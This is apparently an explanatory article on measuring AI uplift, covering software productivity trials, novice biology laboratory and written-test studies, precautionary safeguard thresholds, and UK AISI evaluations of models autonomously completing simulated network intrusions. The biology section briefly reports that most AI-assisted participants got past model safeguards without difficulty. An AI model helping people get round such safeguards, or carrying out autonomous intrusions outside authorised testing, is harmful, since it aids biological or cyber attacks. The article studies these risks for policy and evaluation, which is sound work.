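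An upper estimate of the speed-up has to rely on assumptions about the missing work. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) adjusts for both missing tasks and missing developers, using values deliberately chosen to favour large speed-ups. This raises the overall estimate from about 6% to 20%, though the author does not present 20% as a best guess.

Some developers also abandoned tasks after the coin flip ruled out AI, and one completed none of their no-AI tasks. If people abandon the slowest tasks, work without AI looks faster than it is, which biases the comparison. Recorded times also became less reliable. For example, someone who runs two agents at once for two hours and records two hours for each task appears to have worked four hours.

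The redesigns METR is considering have their own problems. If the researchers choose the tasks, developers can't withhold any, but the tasks may not resemble ordinary work. Assigning each developer to use AI for all tasks or none would also reduce withholding, but even fewer AI enthusiasts would agree to take part, and the estimate would be less precise. Shorter trials with higher pay might persuade more people to follow the rules.

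### Twice as many pull requests

Records of ordinary work avoid the problem of refusals, since nobody has to give up AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging. The average active developer opened 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

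Much else could have changed in that time, so the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same, a method called difference-in-differences. If an adopter's output rises by 50% while a colleague's rises by 20%, the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5 / 1.2 = 1.25. This estimate is correct only if the adopter's output would otherwise have followed the same trend as the colleague's. Output was flat before adoption, which supports this assumption, but the result would still be biased if a developer adopted AI when starting a busier project.

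| Comparison | Pull requests relative to baseline |
|---|---|
| Company average, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Developers before and after adoption, at April 2026 usage | 1.72 |
| The same, adjusted for changes in each calendar month | 1.46 |
| One average step for all months of use, with the same adjustment | 1.22 |
| Methods using only people who had not yet adopted as controls | 1.14 and 1.18 |

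He and colleagues prefer the estimate of 1.46. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain grew with accumulated use. This second part could be too high, because productive developers accumulate AI-written code faster. It could also be too low, because the monthly adjustment also removes any effect of better AI models that raised everyone's output at the same time. The two estimates in the last row are not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Overall, the evidence that AI raises output is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of gain.

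A public target also gives people a reason to inflate the count. The simplest way would be to split work into smaller pull requests, but the median size rose from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. New features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests overall, so the increase did not come mainly from routine maintenance. These checks are good evidence against splitting, but not against padding, since longer code would also make pull requests larger. The researchers also could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old defects or ones AI had introduced.

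The count also left out a decline in code review. The number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which makes a sudden collapse in quality unlikely, but gradual damage could still appear later.

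The setting was unusually favourable, with no limit on spending on AI tools. Adopting the tools raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the gain was not statistically significant. This is broadly consistent with METR's finding that AI slowed developers down on mature projects.

### From writing code to releasing it

Pull requests are a surrogate outcome for useful software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, and found that the measured benefit of AI tools shrinks as the outcome gets closer to a finished product. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as expected without them. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved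 bundles of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases.

The study matches each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Current non-adopters would be a poor comparison because many may use AI without leaving a public trace. However, anything else that changed between the two years could affect the result. People may also adopt a tool just as they enter a busy period, so the researchers required the matched developer to have made a pull request on the corresponding date. They also applied the method to tools without AI and found very small effects. This makes it more credible that AI caused much of the rise in commits, although the data cover only public projects.

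The fall from commits to releases is harder to interpret. Each result is an average of individual percentage changes, so the releases analysis must exclude anyone who had made no releases before adopting AI. For GitHub's own autonomous agent, this leaves about 7,300 adopters, compared with 57,000 in the commits analysis. Developers who already release software may gain less from AI, in which case part of the apparent bottleneck comes from comparing different people.

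Averaging percentages also gives occasional programmers a lot of weight. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average increase is 55%, but total commits rise by only 11%. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers, so the 180% average probably overstates the growth in total commits.

Evidence from app stores does not depend on these averages. Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps across four marketplaces but no increase in total use of new apps. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need time to find good ones. These are market totals, so they can't show how many of the new apps exist because of AI.

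The share of code that AI writes is an even weaker guide to uplift. At the company with the doubling target, about 90% of pull requests carried an AI label by April 2026, but the preferred estimate of the gain was 1.46. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues estimate in *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the US but has raised programmers' output of code by only 3.6%. Much of what AI writes seems to replace code that people would have written themselves.

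### The bottleneck arithmetic

Even a large, genuine gain in coding speed can have a modest effect on a whole project. Consider a project that takes 100 hours, half of them spent coding. If coding becomes eight times faster, those 50 hours fall to 6.25 and the whole project takes 56.25 hours. It is therefore 100 / 56.25 ≈ 1.8 times faster. In general:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the original time spent coding, and k is how many times faster coding becomes. When s is one half, even instant coding would only double the overall speed. Making the rest of the work 1.5 times faster as well would raise the total speed-up from 1.8 to about 2.5, more than instant coding alone could achieve.

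The calculation assumes that people can use the saved hours for other work the project needs. If the next step depends on reviewers who have no spare time, the gain is smaller. Demirer and colleagues describe this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Their estimate for code and the human work that follows it is 0.25, which is close to zero. Suppose 1% more code would initially raise output by 0.5%. Their formula then implies that unlimited code, with no additional human effort, would raise output by only 26%.

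### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Kwa estimates researcher uplift from an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output. If every project still needed the same mix of work, coding eight times faster would produce only 1.8 times as much code. Unless the code has become longer or less useful, people must be doing a different mix of work.

In Kwa's simplest model, research output equals code^a × other work^(1 − a), where a is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets a to one half and assumes that AI helps only with coding. Eight times as much code then gives 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much research output. The result depends heavily on a. If a were one third, research output would only double.

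Kwa's more general model allows different elasticities between code and other work. It assumes that researchers divide their time in the way that produces the most research. For eight times as much code and an original coding share of one half, the model gives:

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up required | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 272 times | 1.5% | 2.5 |
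| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 |

The estimated uplift hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If the two are poor substitutes, researchers would produce eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free almost all the time they used to spend on it. If they are good substitutes, researchers would spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up would produce the same increase.

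Kwa considers a 23-fold speed-up implausibly high, so he rules out elasticities below about 0.5. The estimate of 0.25 from GitHub is well below that limit, but it describes successive stages of software production rather than a researcher's week, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, if the elasticity at Anthropic is near 0.25, some of the extra code probably has little value.

Kwa's first caveat is that AI may write longer code for the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers had both tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't, and their completed pull requests added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. If Anthropic's code is longer by the central estimate of 1.83 times, the real increase in output is about 4.4-fold and the simple model's uplift falls to 2.1. Kwa doubts that longer code explains more than a factor of about two. Output per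 person was already 2.5 times the baseline in late 2025, when AI probably wrote most of the code, and longer code is unlikely to explain most of the rise since then.

Other replies questioned the value of the code. Nate Rush, a co-author of the 2025 trial, suggested that code might be 1.5 times as long and that about half of it might have very little value. The real increase would then be about 2.7-fold, and the same model would give an uplift of 1.6. A commenter suspected that most of the new code is for products such as Claude Code, which may bring in customers without advancing research. Another, who writes software with agents, said he was limited mainly by ideas for products, and that he now tests more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Kwa replied that his model already assumes diminishing returns to additional code, but accepted that they could diminish faster than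 he assumed.

The assumption that researchers allocate their time well may be the weakest part of the argument. Because people choose to write the additional code, Kwa infers that it is valuable. But they may also write it because they enjoy using AI, or because managers can easily count it. METR's developers thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and people who make that mistake could also spend too long on coding. Kwa notes that the mistake was partly due to the developers' inexperience with AI tools, which would not apply at Anthropic.

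His central estimate is about 2.5, but given the objections, anything from about 1.5 to 3 is reasonable. Anthropic could narrow this range by recording how much time its researchers spend coding. It could also test for padding, as one commenter proposed, by having AI delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the code does.

Even if researcher uplift at Anthropic is above two, the company's progress may not have doubled. Kwa cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the pace of progress rises with researcher uplift to the power 0.55 if compute stays the same. Under this rule, an uplift of 2.5 speeds up progress about 1.7 times, and Rush's figures give about 1.3. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of 3.5. Kwa's central estimate is close to the 1.6 implied by METR's assessment of Anthropic,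 but both figures are too uncertain for the agreement to be strong evidence.

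## How much AI helps novices with biology

Novices using AI models from mid-2025 scored about four times as high on one difficult biology test as they did with the internet alone. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, models from the same period did not detectably change how many novices finished the core tasks. These results are compatible because a test score is a surrogate outcome, like the pull requests in the software studies. In biology, the surrogate is further from the outcome that matters because someone has to do the work by hand.

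### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose materials that posed little danger and kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody could produce anything harmful by completing them all. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three tasks at the core of the process.

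Participants received goals but no instructions. They had to find a method, pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and work out how to use the equipment. They could try each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know who had used AI.

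| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.76 |
| Grew cells successfully, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Grew cells successfully, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

(The P-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect.)

AI looked most useful for growing cells, one of the three core tasks, and the AI group also succeeded at it about six days sooner. The last row of the table is significant at the 5% level, but it deserves less weight than the row above it. It leaves out 25 people who missed too many sessions, and excluding people based on what they did after random assignment can make the groups less comparable. Hong and colleagues also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a significant result by chance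 more likely.

The share of participants who reached each intermediate step was higher in the AI group for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the non-profit Active Site's summary of the trial it ran, describes a positive trend. The data show this trend, but the 21 steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. A few able people in one group can therefore put it ahead on a whole series of steps.

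After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that AI's effects on the tasks are related, so data from the other tasks help estimate the effect on a task with few successes. It also allows for differences in ability between participants. The model estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and about an 86% probability that AI helps at all.

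The model's estimate of the effect on the core sequence of three tasks is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would not correctly estimate this effect, because 1.42 is a prediction for a hypothetical new task. The sequence consists of particular tasks, and fewer people in the AI group finished one of them.

### What four successes against five can show

The researchers had expected many more successes. Based on pilot simulations, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core sequence. They chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, known as 90% statistical power. Experts and experienced forecasters, surveyed separately, predicted 12% and 27%.

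The internet group had only five successes, so the AI group would have needed 13 for a significant result. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

Rare successes cause this problem because luck has a large effect on small counts. A group that would produce 5 successes on average will often produce 3 to 7, and a group that would produce 10 on average will often produce 7 to 13. The table shows roughly how many people a trial needs in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a doubled success rate, using the type of test the researchers planned for.

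| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 90 |
| 10% | 20% | 210 |
| 5% | 10% | 470 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,500 |

The null result rules out some large effects, though it does not establish that uplift is zero. Which effects it rules out depends on whether we state uplift as a difference or a ratio. The forecasters' predictions of 12% and 27% imply a rise of 15 percentage points, or a factor of 2.25. The 95% interval for the difference, about −9 to 6 points, excludes that rise, but the interval for the ratio extends to 2.62 and so includes that factor. In a note on lessons from the trial, METR (2026) reports that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, because the trial showed that the work was much harder for novices than people had thought, with or without AI.

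A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows the same problem. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reports on ten employees with no laboratory experience, half of whom could use OpenAI's o1 as well as the internet. Three of the five with AI completed a three-day task on the first attempt, as did one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. A second attempt brought the AI group's total to four. The paper gives the control group's total as three, although its account of the second attempts implies two.

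Staff at Los Alamos also helped anyone who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups and made the effect of AI harder to see. The pilot is mainly useful for its observations. An earlier version of ChatGPT that could use video and audio kept telling people to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. The o1 model seemed to fix this, but participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

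The Los Alamos researchers recommend choosing tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, since a task the control group finds easy leaves no room for improvement. But if the task remains very hard with AI, as the core sequence did, almost nobody succeeds in either group and the trial has little statistical power. Researchers can't know in advance whether AI will make a task feasible, so it makes sense to measure progress through the intermediate steps as well.

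### Being offered AI and using it well

Hong and colleagues estimated the effect of being offered AI. They counted everyone in the group to which chance had assigned them, including people who dropped out or hardly used the models. This keeps the comparison fair, but the effect of using AI well could be larger. If offering AI does nothing for people who use it badly, then:

effect of the offer = share who use AI well × effect on those people

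Suppose half of the participants use AI well and it raises their chance of success by eight percentage points, while the other half gain nothing. The trial would then find an average effect of four points. An attacker with months to practise might learn to use AI well and gain the full eight.

In the trial, participants' use of AI ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Models can sometimes diagnose a problem from a photograph, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. All participants had received four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups.

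Hong and colleagues found that heavier AI users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. They take this as evidence against the idea that more AI use simply brings better results. But the researchers didn't assign how much people used AI, and those who struggled may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. The estimate is also imprecise, with an odds ratio of 1.39 for heavier use and an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Limiting the comparison to regular attenders doesn't answer the question either, because it selects people for attendance rather than for how well they used AI.

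A better design would give a random subset of the AI group much more training. The difference between the two AI groups would then show how much skill with AI matters. METR notes that a trial measures a model's abilities and its users' skill together. It also notes that other people may take months after a model's release to build tools that make it more useful, so an early trial could underestimate what the model eventually makes possible.

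### Keeping AI out of the control group

Hong and colleagues blocked AI-written search answers and all known AI services on the laptops and phones they provided and on the laboratory's network, to keep the control group from using AI. They also blocked email and messaging, and prohibited participants from studying the tasks at home. In an exit survey, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI, each in no more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change any conclusion. Participants may have under-reported their AI use, but it would have to be far more common than reported to hide a large effect.

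Rules against using AI are harder to enforce in studies that people complete on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had control participants switch to a search tab without AI answers, and tracked the use of models on their own platform. They acknowledge that some people might have used AI elsewhere, although most people taking the written tests were staff paid by the hour, who had little to gain from cheating.

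Successfully blocking AI creates a different problem, because a web without AI is becoming an unrealistic baseline. Suppose that 5% of novices would complete some task using an AI-free web, 8% using ordinary search with AI answers, and 12% using the best new model. The new model adds seven percentage points over the AI-free web and multiplies success by 2.4, which measures the contribution of AI as a whole. It adds four points over ordinary search and multiplies success by 1.5, which measures the effect of releasing that model. A company deciding whether to release a new model needs the comparison with ordinary search, but the biology trials mostly estimate the comparison with an AI-free web.

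### Novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues studied 57 novices who worked only on computers. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered questions from six written tests over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with the internet alone. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and most did one long task, either with AI or with the internet alone. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with AI could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% used it.

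Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of roughly three and a half. Zhang and colleagues describe participants with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

Novices scored 41.3% with AI and 10.4% without it on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a fourfold gain. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory problems, they scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it. Experts who could use the internet but not AI scored 31.0% on the first test and 22.2% on the second. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, including these two. The exception was a molecular biology test, on which the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with AI scored 25.3%.

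The comparison with experts may favor the novices, because experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while Zhang and colleagues designed the study to give novices ample time. The results on the written tests come from only ten people. They answered many questions, so their own average scores are fairly precise, but ten people are too few to represent novices in general.

AI often scored higher by itself than novices did with its help. On the molecular biology test, the best AI result was 49.2%, almost twice the score of the novices who could consult several models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This makes sense for a written test, where anyone who copies a model's answers gets the model's score. Much of the measured uplift therefore reflects the models' ability to answer the questions, and not necessarily what the novices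 learned.

AI did not help novices on one long virology task, where they scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Both groups had the scientific paper that contained the key information, which may have removed the advantage AI usually gives in finding it. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

### Why the gains shrink at the bench

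The three studies look contradictory only if we treat their percentages as measurements of the same thing.

| Study | Novices | Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 10 on the written tests | Score on one hard test | 41.3% | 10.4% |
| *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* | 10 | Completed a three-day laboratory task at the first attempt | 60% | 20% |
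| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Completed the core sequence within eight weeks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The studies also used different models and gave participants different amounts of time. A test score averages many separate answers, while a laboratory task requires every essential step to work. No two studies used the same people, so these figures can't show whether the people who gain most on a test also gain most in the laboratory.

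Even a fourfold gain in knowledge could be hard to detect in a laboratory. Suppose a novice needs both a workable plan and the skill to carry it out to succeed. If AI raises the chance of having a workable plan from 20% to 80%, and one in ten people with such a plan can carry it out, the success rate rises from 2% to 8%. A trial with 77 people in each group would produce, on average, about two successes without AI and six with it, and would fail to detect the difference about half the time.

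The knowledge gain from AI may also be smaller over eight weeks than on a test, because people without AI have time to find much of the same information elsewhere. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can show a beginner what careful handling or a healthy sample looks like, which is hard to describe in text.

Mistakes also matter more in a laboratory than on a test. A model that gives correct advice 90% of the time would score very well on a test, but if a task has 20 essential steps and nobody catches the errors, it would get all 20 right only 12% of the time. Novices often can't recognise an error. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly produced plausible but wrong answers. Between the second and eighth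 weeks, people using AI came to think it less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

A reanalysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks suggests that wrong advice mattered more than it first appeared to. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the think tank RAND, looks closely at one of the core tasks. Sixty people in the AI group had requested materials for it, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 completed the task, so it seemed that most people failed because they lacked practical skill.

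But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of them right, and then used the wrong ones. In their final attempts, only 29 people used materials and a method that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, compared with 21% for all 56. If AI had given all 60 people a workable plan and the success rate had stayed at 41%, about 25 would have succeeded, twice as many as actually did. The true number might be lower because, as Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge, people who chose badly may also be less skilled at the bench.

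This analysis weakens the claim that a lack of hands-on skill is an insurmountable barrier for novices. Choosing materials is a problem that a model can solve on a computer, so models that do it better could raise novices' success at the bench without any improvement in their practical skill. The analysis doesn't show whether AI helped or harmed people on this task compared with the internet, because that would require the same breakdown for the control group.

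### Models from 2026

No public laboratory trial has yet tested novices with a 2026 model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found, and handle poorly written prompts better. These improvements are a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial. But correct advice is a surrogate outcome, and only a trial could show whether novices would follow it successfully.

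Some companies now test AI on problems taken from laboratory practice. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records from 20 points in real research projects and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's own decisions. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge, which suggests that an expert who knows what to ask could get more from them than a novice. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a similar benchmark of 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. Neither benchmark measures uplift, because no people take part.

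Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial with people and a 2026 model, but the participants were PhD-level biologists who produced written work instead of carrying out experiments. The trial is therefore more relevant to Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons than to its threshold for people with basic training.

Newer laboratory results are lacking partly because trials are slow. AI companies released four leading models while Hong and colleagues' participants were still working. According to METR, preparing and running the trial took four people more than a year, though at $1.9 million it cost about as much as a major biology benchmark. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that companies apply to every new model. Several trials with successive models could show whether test scores and laboratory success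 rise together, whereas one trial can't establish how well the scores predict that success.

### From trial results to safeguards

Companies have had to decide on safeguards before this evidence exists. Anthropic's 2025 trial for Claude Opus 4 measured how much the model helped novices plan to acquire biological weapons. According to Zhang and colleagues, the trial showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections. They add that previous uplift studies had as few as eight to ten participants, and that trials of one model at a time don't measure what attackers could do by combining several. Because the trial assessed plans, which are a surrogate outcome, it could show that the model improved them but not that participants could have carried them out.

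Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models could help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. The rule they followed requires action unless the evidence shows that uplift is small, whereas a more conventional scientific rule would wait for evidence that it is large.

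*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed version of the second rule. The study, from Amazon and a consultancy, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its 527 participants, 139 of them in the biology part, had limited scientific training and wrote attack plans for invented scenarios. Some worked without an AI model, some had one from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model, then revised it with the model on a second day. Experts scored the plans without knowing which involved AI.

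Under this framework, uplift is "material" only if the improvement on some score is statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons and is at least 10% of the scoring range. Both conditions must hold for plans written with AI from scratch and for plans revised with it. For biology, Gupta and colleagues found no material uplift, although experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% of cases. Only the radiological plans met the full standard. Amazon then added safety training and stronger filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds in a second round of testing.

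Stating the rule in advance prevents a company from choosing a convenient definition after seeing the results. But this rule can easily miss real uplift. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting the effect on new plans and the same chance on revised ones, and the two are independent, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both.

Another problem is that, for estimated probabilities of success, the minimum of 10% of the range means a rise of ten percentage points. In the biology part, the lowest average estimate of the chance that an AI-assisted plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. Even if the model had tripled the chance to reach that level, the rise would have been less than two points. The framework can still detect uplift through other scores, such as a plan's accuracy, but a minimum difference in points is a poor measure for rare and catastrophic outcomes.

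All these scores also come from experts judging written plans, which nobody could safely carry out. The null result for biology is therefore no more direct evidence about real attacks than the positive result from Anthropic's trial.

### Precaution and vague thresholds

The case for adding safeguards under uncertainty depends on how much would be lost by adding them needlessly, compared with omitting them when they are needed. Suppose safeguards cost one unit and would prevent an expected loss of 50 units if a model gives novices substantial uplift. They are then worth having whenever the chance of substantial uplift exceeds 2%. A trial that fails to find a significant effect will rarely bring that chance down to 2%. Hong and colleagues' trial certainly doesn't, because its results are compatible with AI doubling novices' success rate.

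Safeguards also take time to build. METR argues that companies should develop them before a trial shows an urgent need, since the filters for dangerous biological requests probably took teams of engineers months to make. If a company runs a model on its own servers, it can tighten the safeguards after release, which makes waiting a few months for a trial more tolerable. It can't tighten them once people have downloaded the model. But safeguards may not work well. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. Filters can also block legitimate scientific questions, and METR expects this problem to grow as AI becomes more useful to scientists.

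The complaint about vague thresholds is serious. Gupta and colleagues point out that companies' safety frameworks differ substantially in how they turn thresholds into tests, and Hong and colleagues note that there is no agreement on how much novice uplift is meaningful. Without a stated size, "we cannot rule it out" can justify almost any decision, and the quality of a trial can have perverse effects. A company with a small, imprecise trial has to add safeguards under a precautionary rule, but can more easily release the model without them under a rule that requires proof of uplift.

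A precautionary company could still be specific by announcing the largest uplift it would tolerate and keeping its safeguards until a trial's whole interval falls below that limit. Hong and colleagues' trial, whose interval ends at 2.62, would have met this condition for mid-2025 models if the limit were a threefold increase in success on the core sequence, but not if it were a doubling. In percentage points, the same result rules out an increase of ten but not of five. The word "significantly" in Anthropic's threshold could refer to any of these limits.

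Choosing the limit requires a judgement about how uplift in a trial affects the risk of an attack. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the trial's results and each other's estimates. Agreement doesn't make the forecasts accurate, and no trial can test them directly. But stating such a link would let a company explain its choice of limit and let others dispute the number.

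## AI-assisted cyber attacks in incident records

Biological attacks are so rare that researchers have to estimate misuse from tests and trials. Criminals and spies attack computer systems every day, so researchers can also look for AI use in real attacks. Incident records prove that attackers use AI, and some describe in detail how. They are much less useful for measuring how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common, because better detection can raise the number of recorded cases as easily as more attacks can.

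### What each kind of evidence can establish

The first of the three kinds of evidence in Goldstein and Sastry's framework is plausibility, which experts test by red-teaming, or trying to make a model do the harmful task once. One success shows that the misuse is plausible, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because a better prompt or an extra tool might have worked.

Performance tests measure how well, how reliably and how cheaply a model performs a harmful task, and ideally whether it improves on other tools. Goldstein and Sastry describe a 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The exercise drew policymakers' attention but did not compare the chatbot with a search engine.

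Only observed use can show who misuses a model, for what purpose and how often, because attackers do not always do what analysts expect. In the 1980s, US government analysts worried that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection. However, observations of use become outdated as soon as a better model appears, since people who ignored one model may adopt the next.

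### A simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has produced some of the most detailed performance evidence. In its simulation "The Last Ones", a model must take over a corporate network by completing 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all 32. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A second simulation, "Cooling Tower", represents an industrial control system.

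| Model | Finished "The Last Ones" | 95% interval for success rate | Finished "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | never |

Ten attempts give only a rough success rate. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports an earlier count for GPT-5.5 of 2 successes in 10 attempts. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still finish at least this far ahead by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on "Cooling Tower" makes a real improvement more likely.

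AISI also estimates time horizons for shorter cyber tasks, at an 80% success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised this to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. But the suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview solved all six every time. As with METR's suite, AISI can't tell whether these models were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

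Both simulations are easier than a real attack on a well-defended company. The model starts with access to the network, nobody is trying to stop it, and it isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but does not conclude that it could defeat good defences.

### Why a model's success is not uplift

AISI's tests involve no attacker, so they measure what a model can do, not how much it adds to what someone could already do. Suppose a model working alone breaks into 60% of some set of systems. A novice who would otherwise never succeed could hand over the whole job and raise their success rate to about 60%. An experienced team that already breaks into 90% of the systems might only save time. Anyone setting a threshold based on uplift therefore has to specify which attackers it covers.

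*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring uplift because it can compare AI agents with people on the same tasks. In an earlier trial at RAND, participants had eight hours and chatbots from August 2025. They almost never solved the harder challenges, and the uplift from AI was not statistically significant. The researchers then gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running on models from early 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, using prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge.

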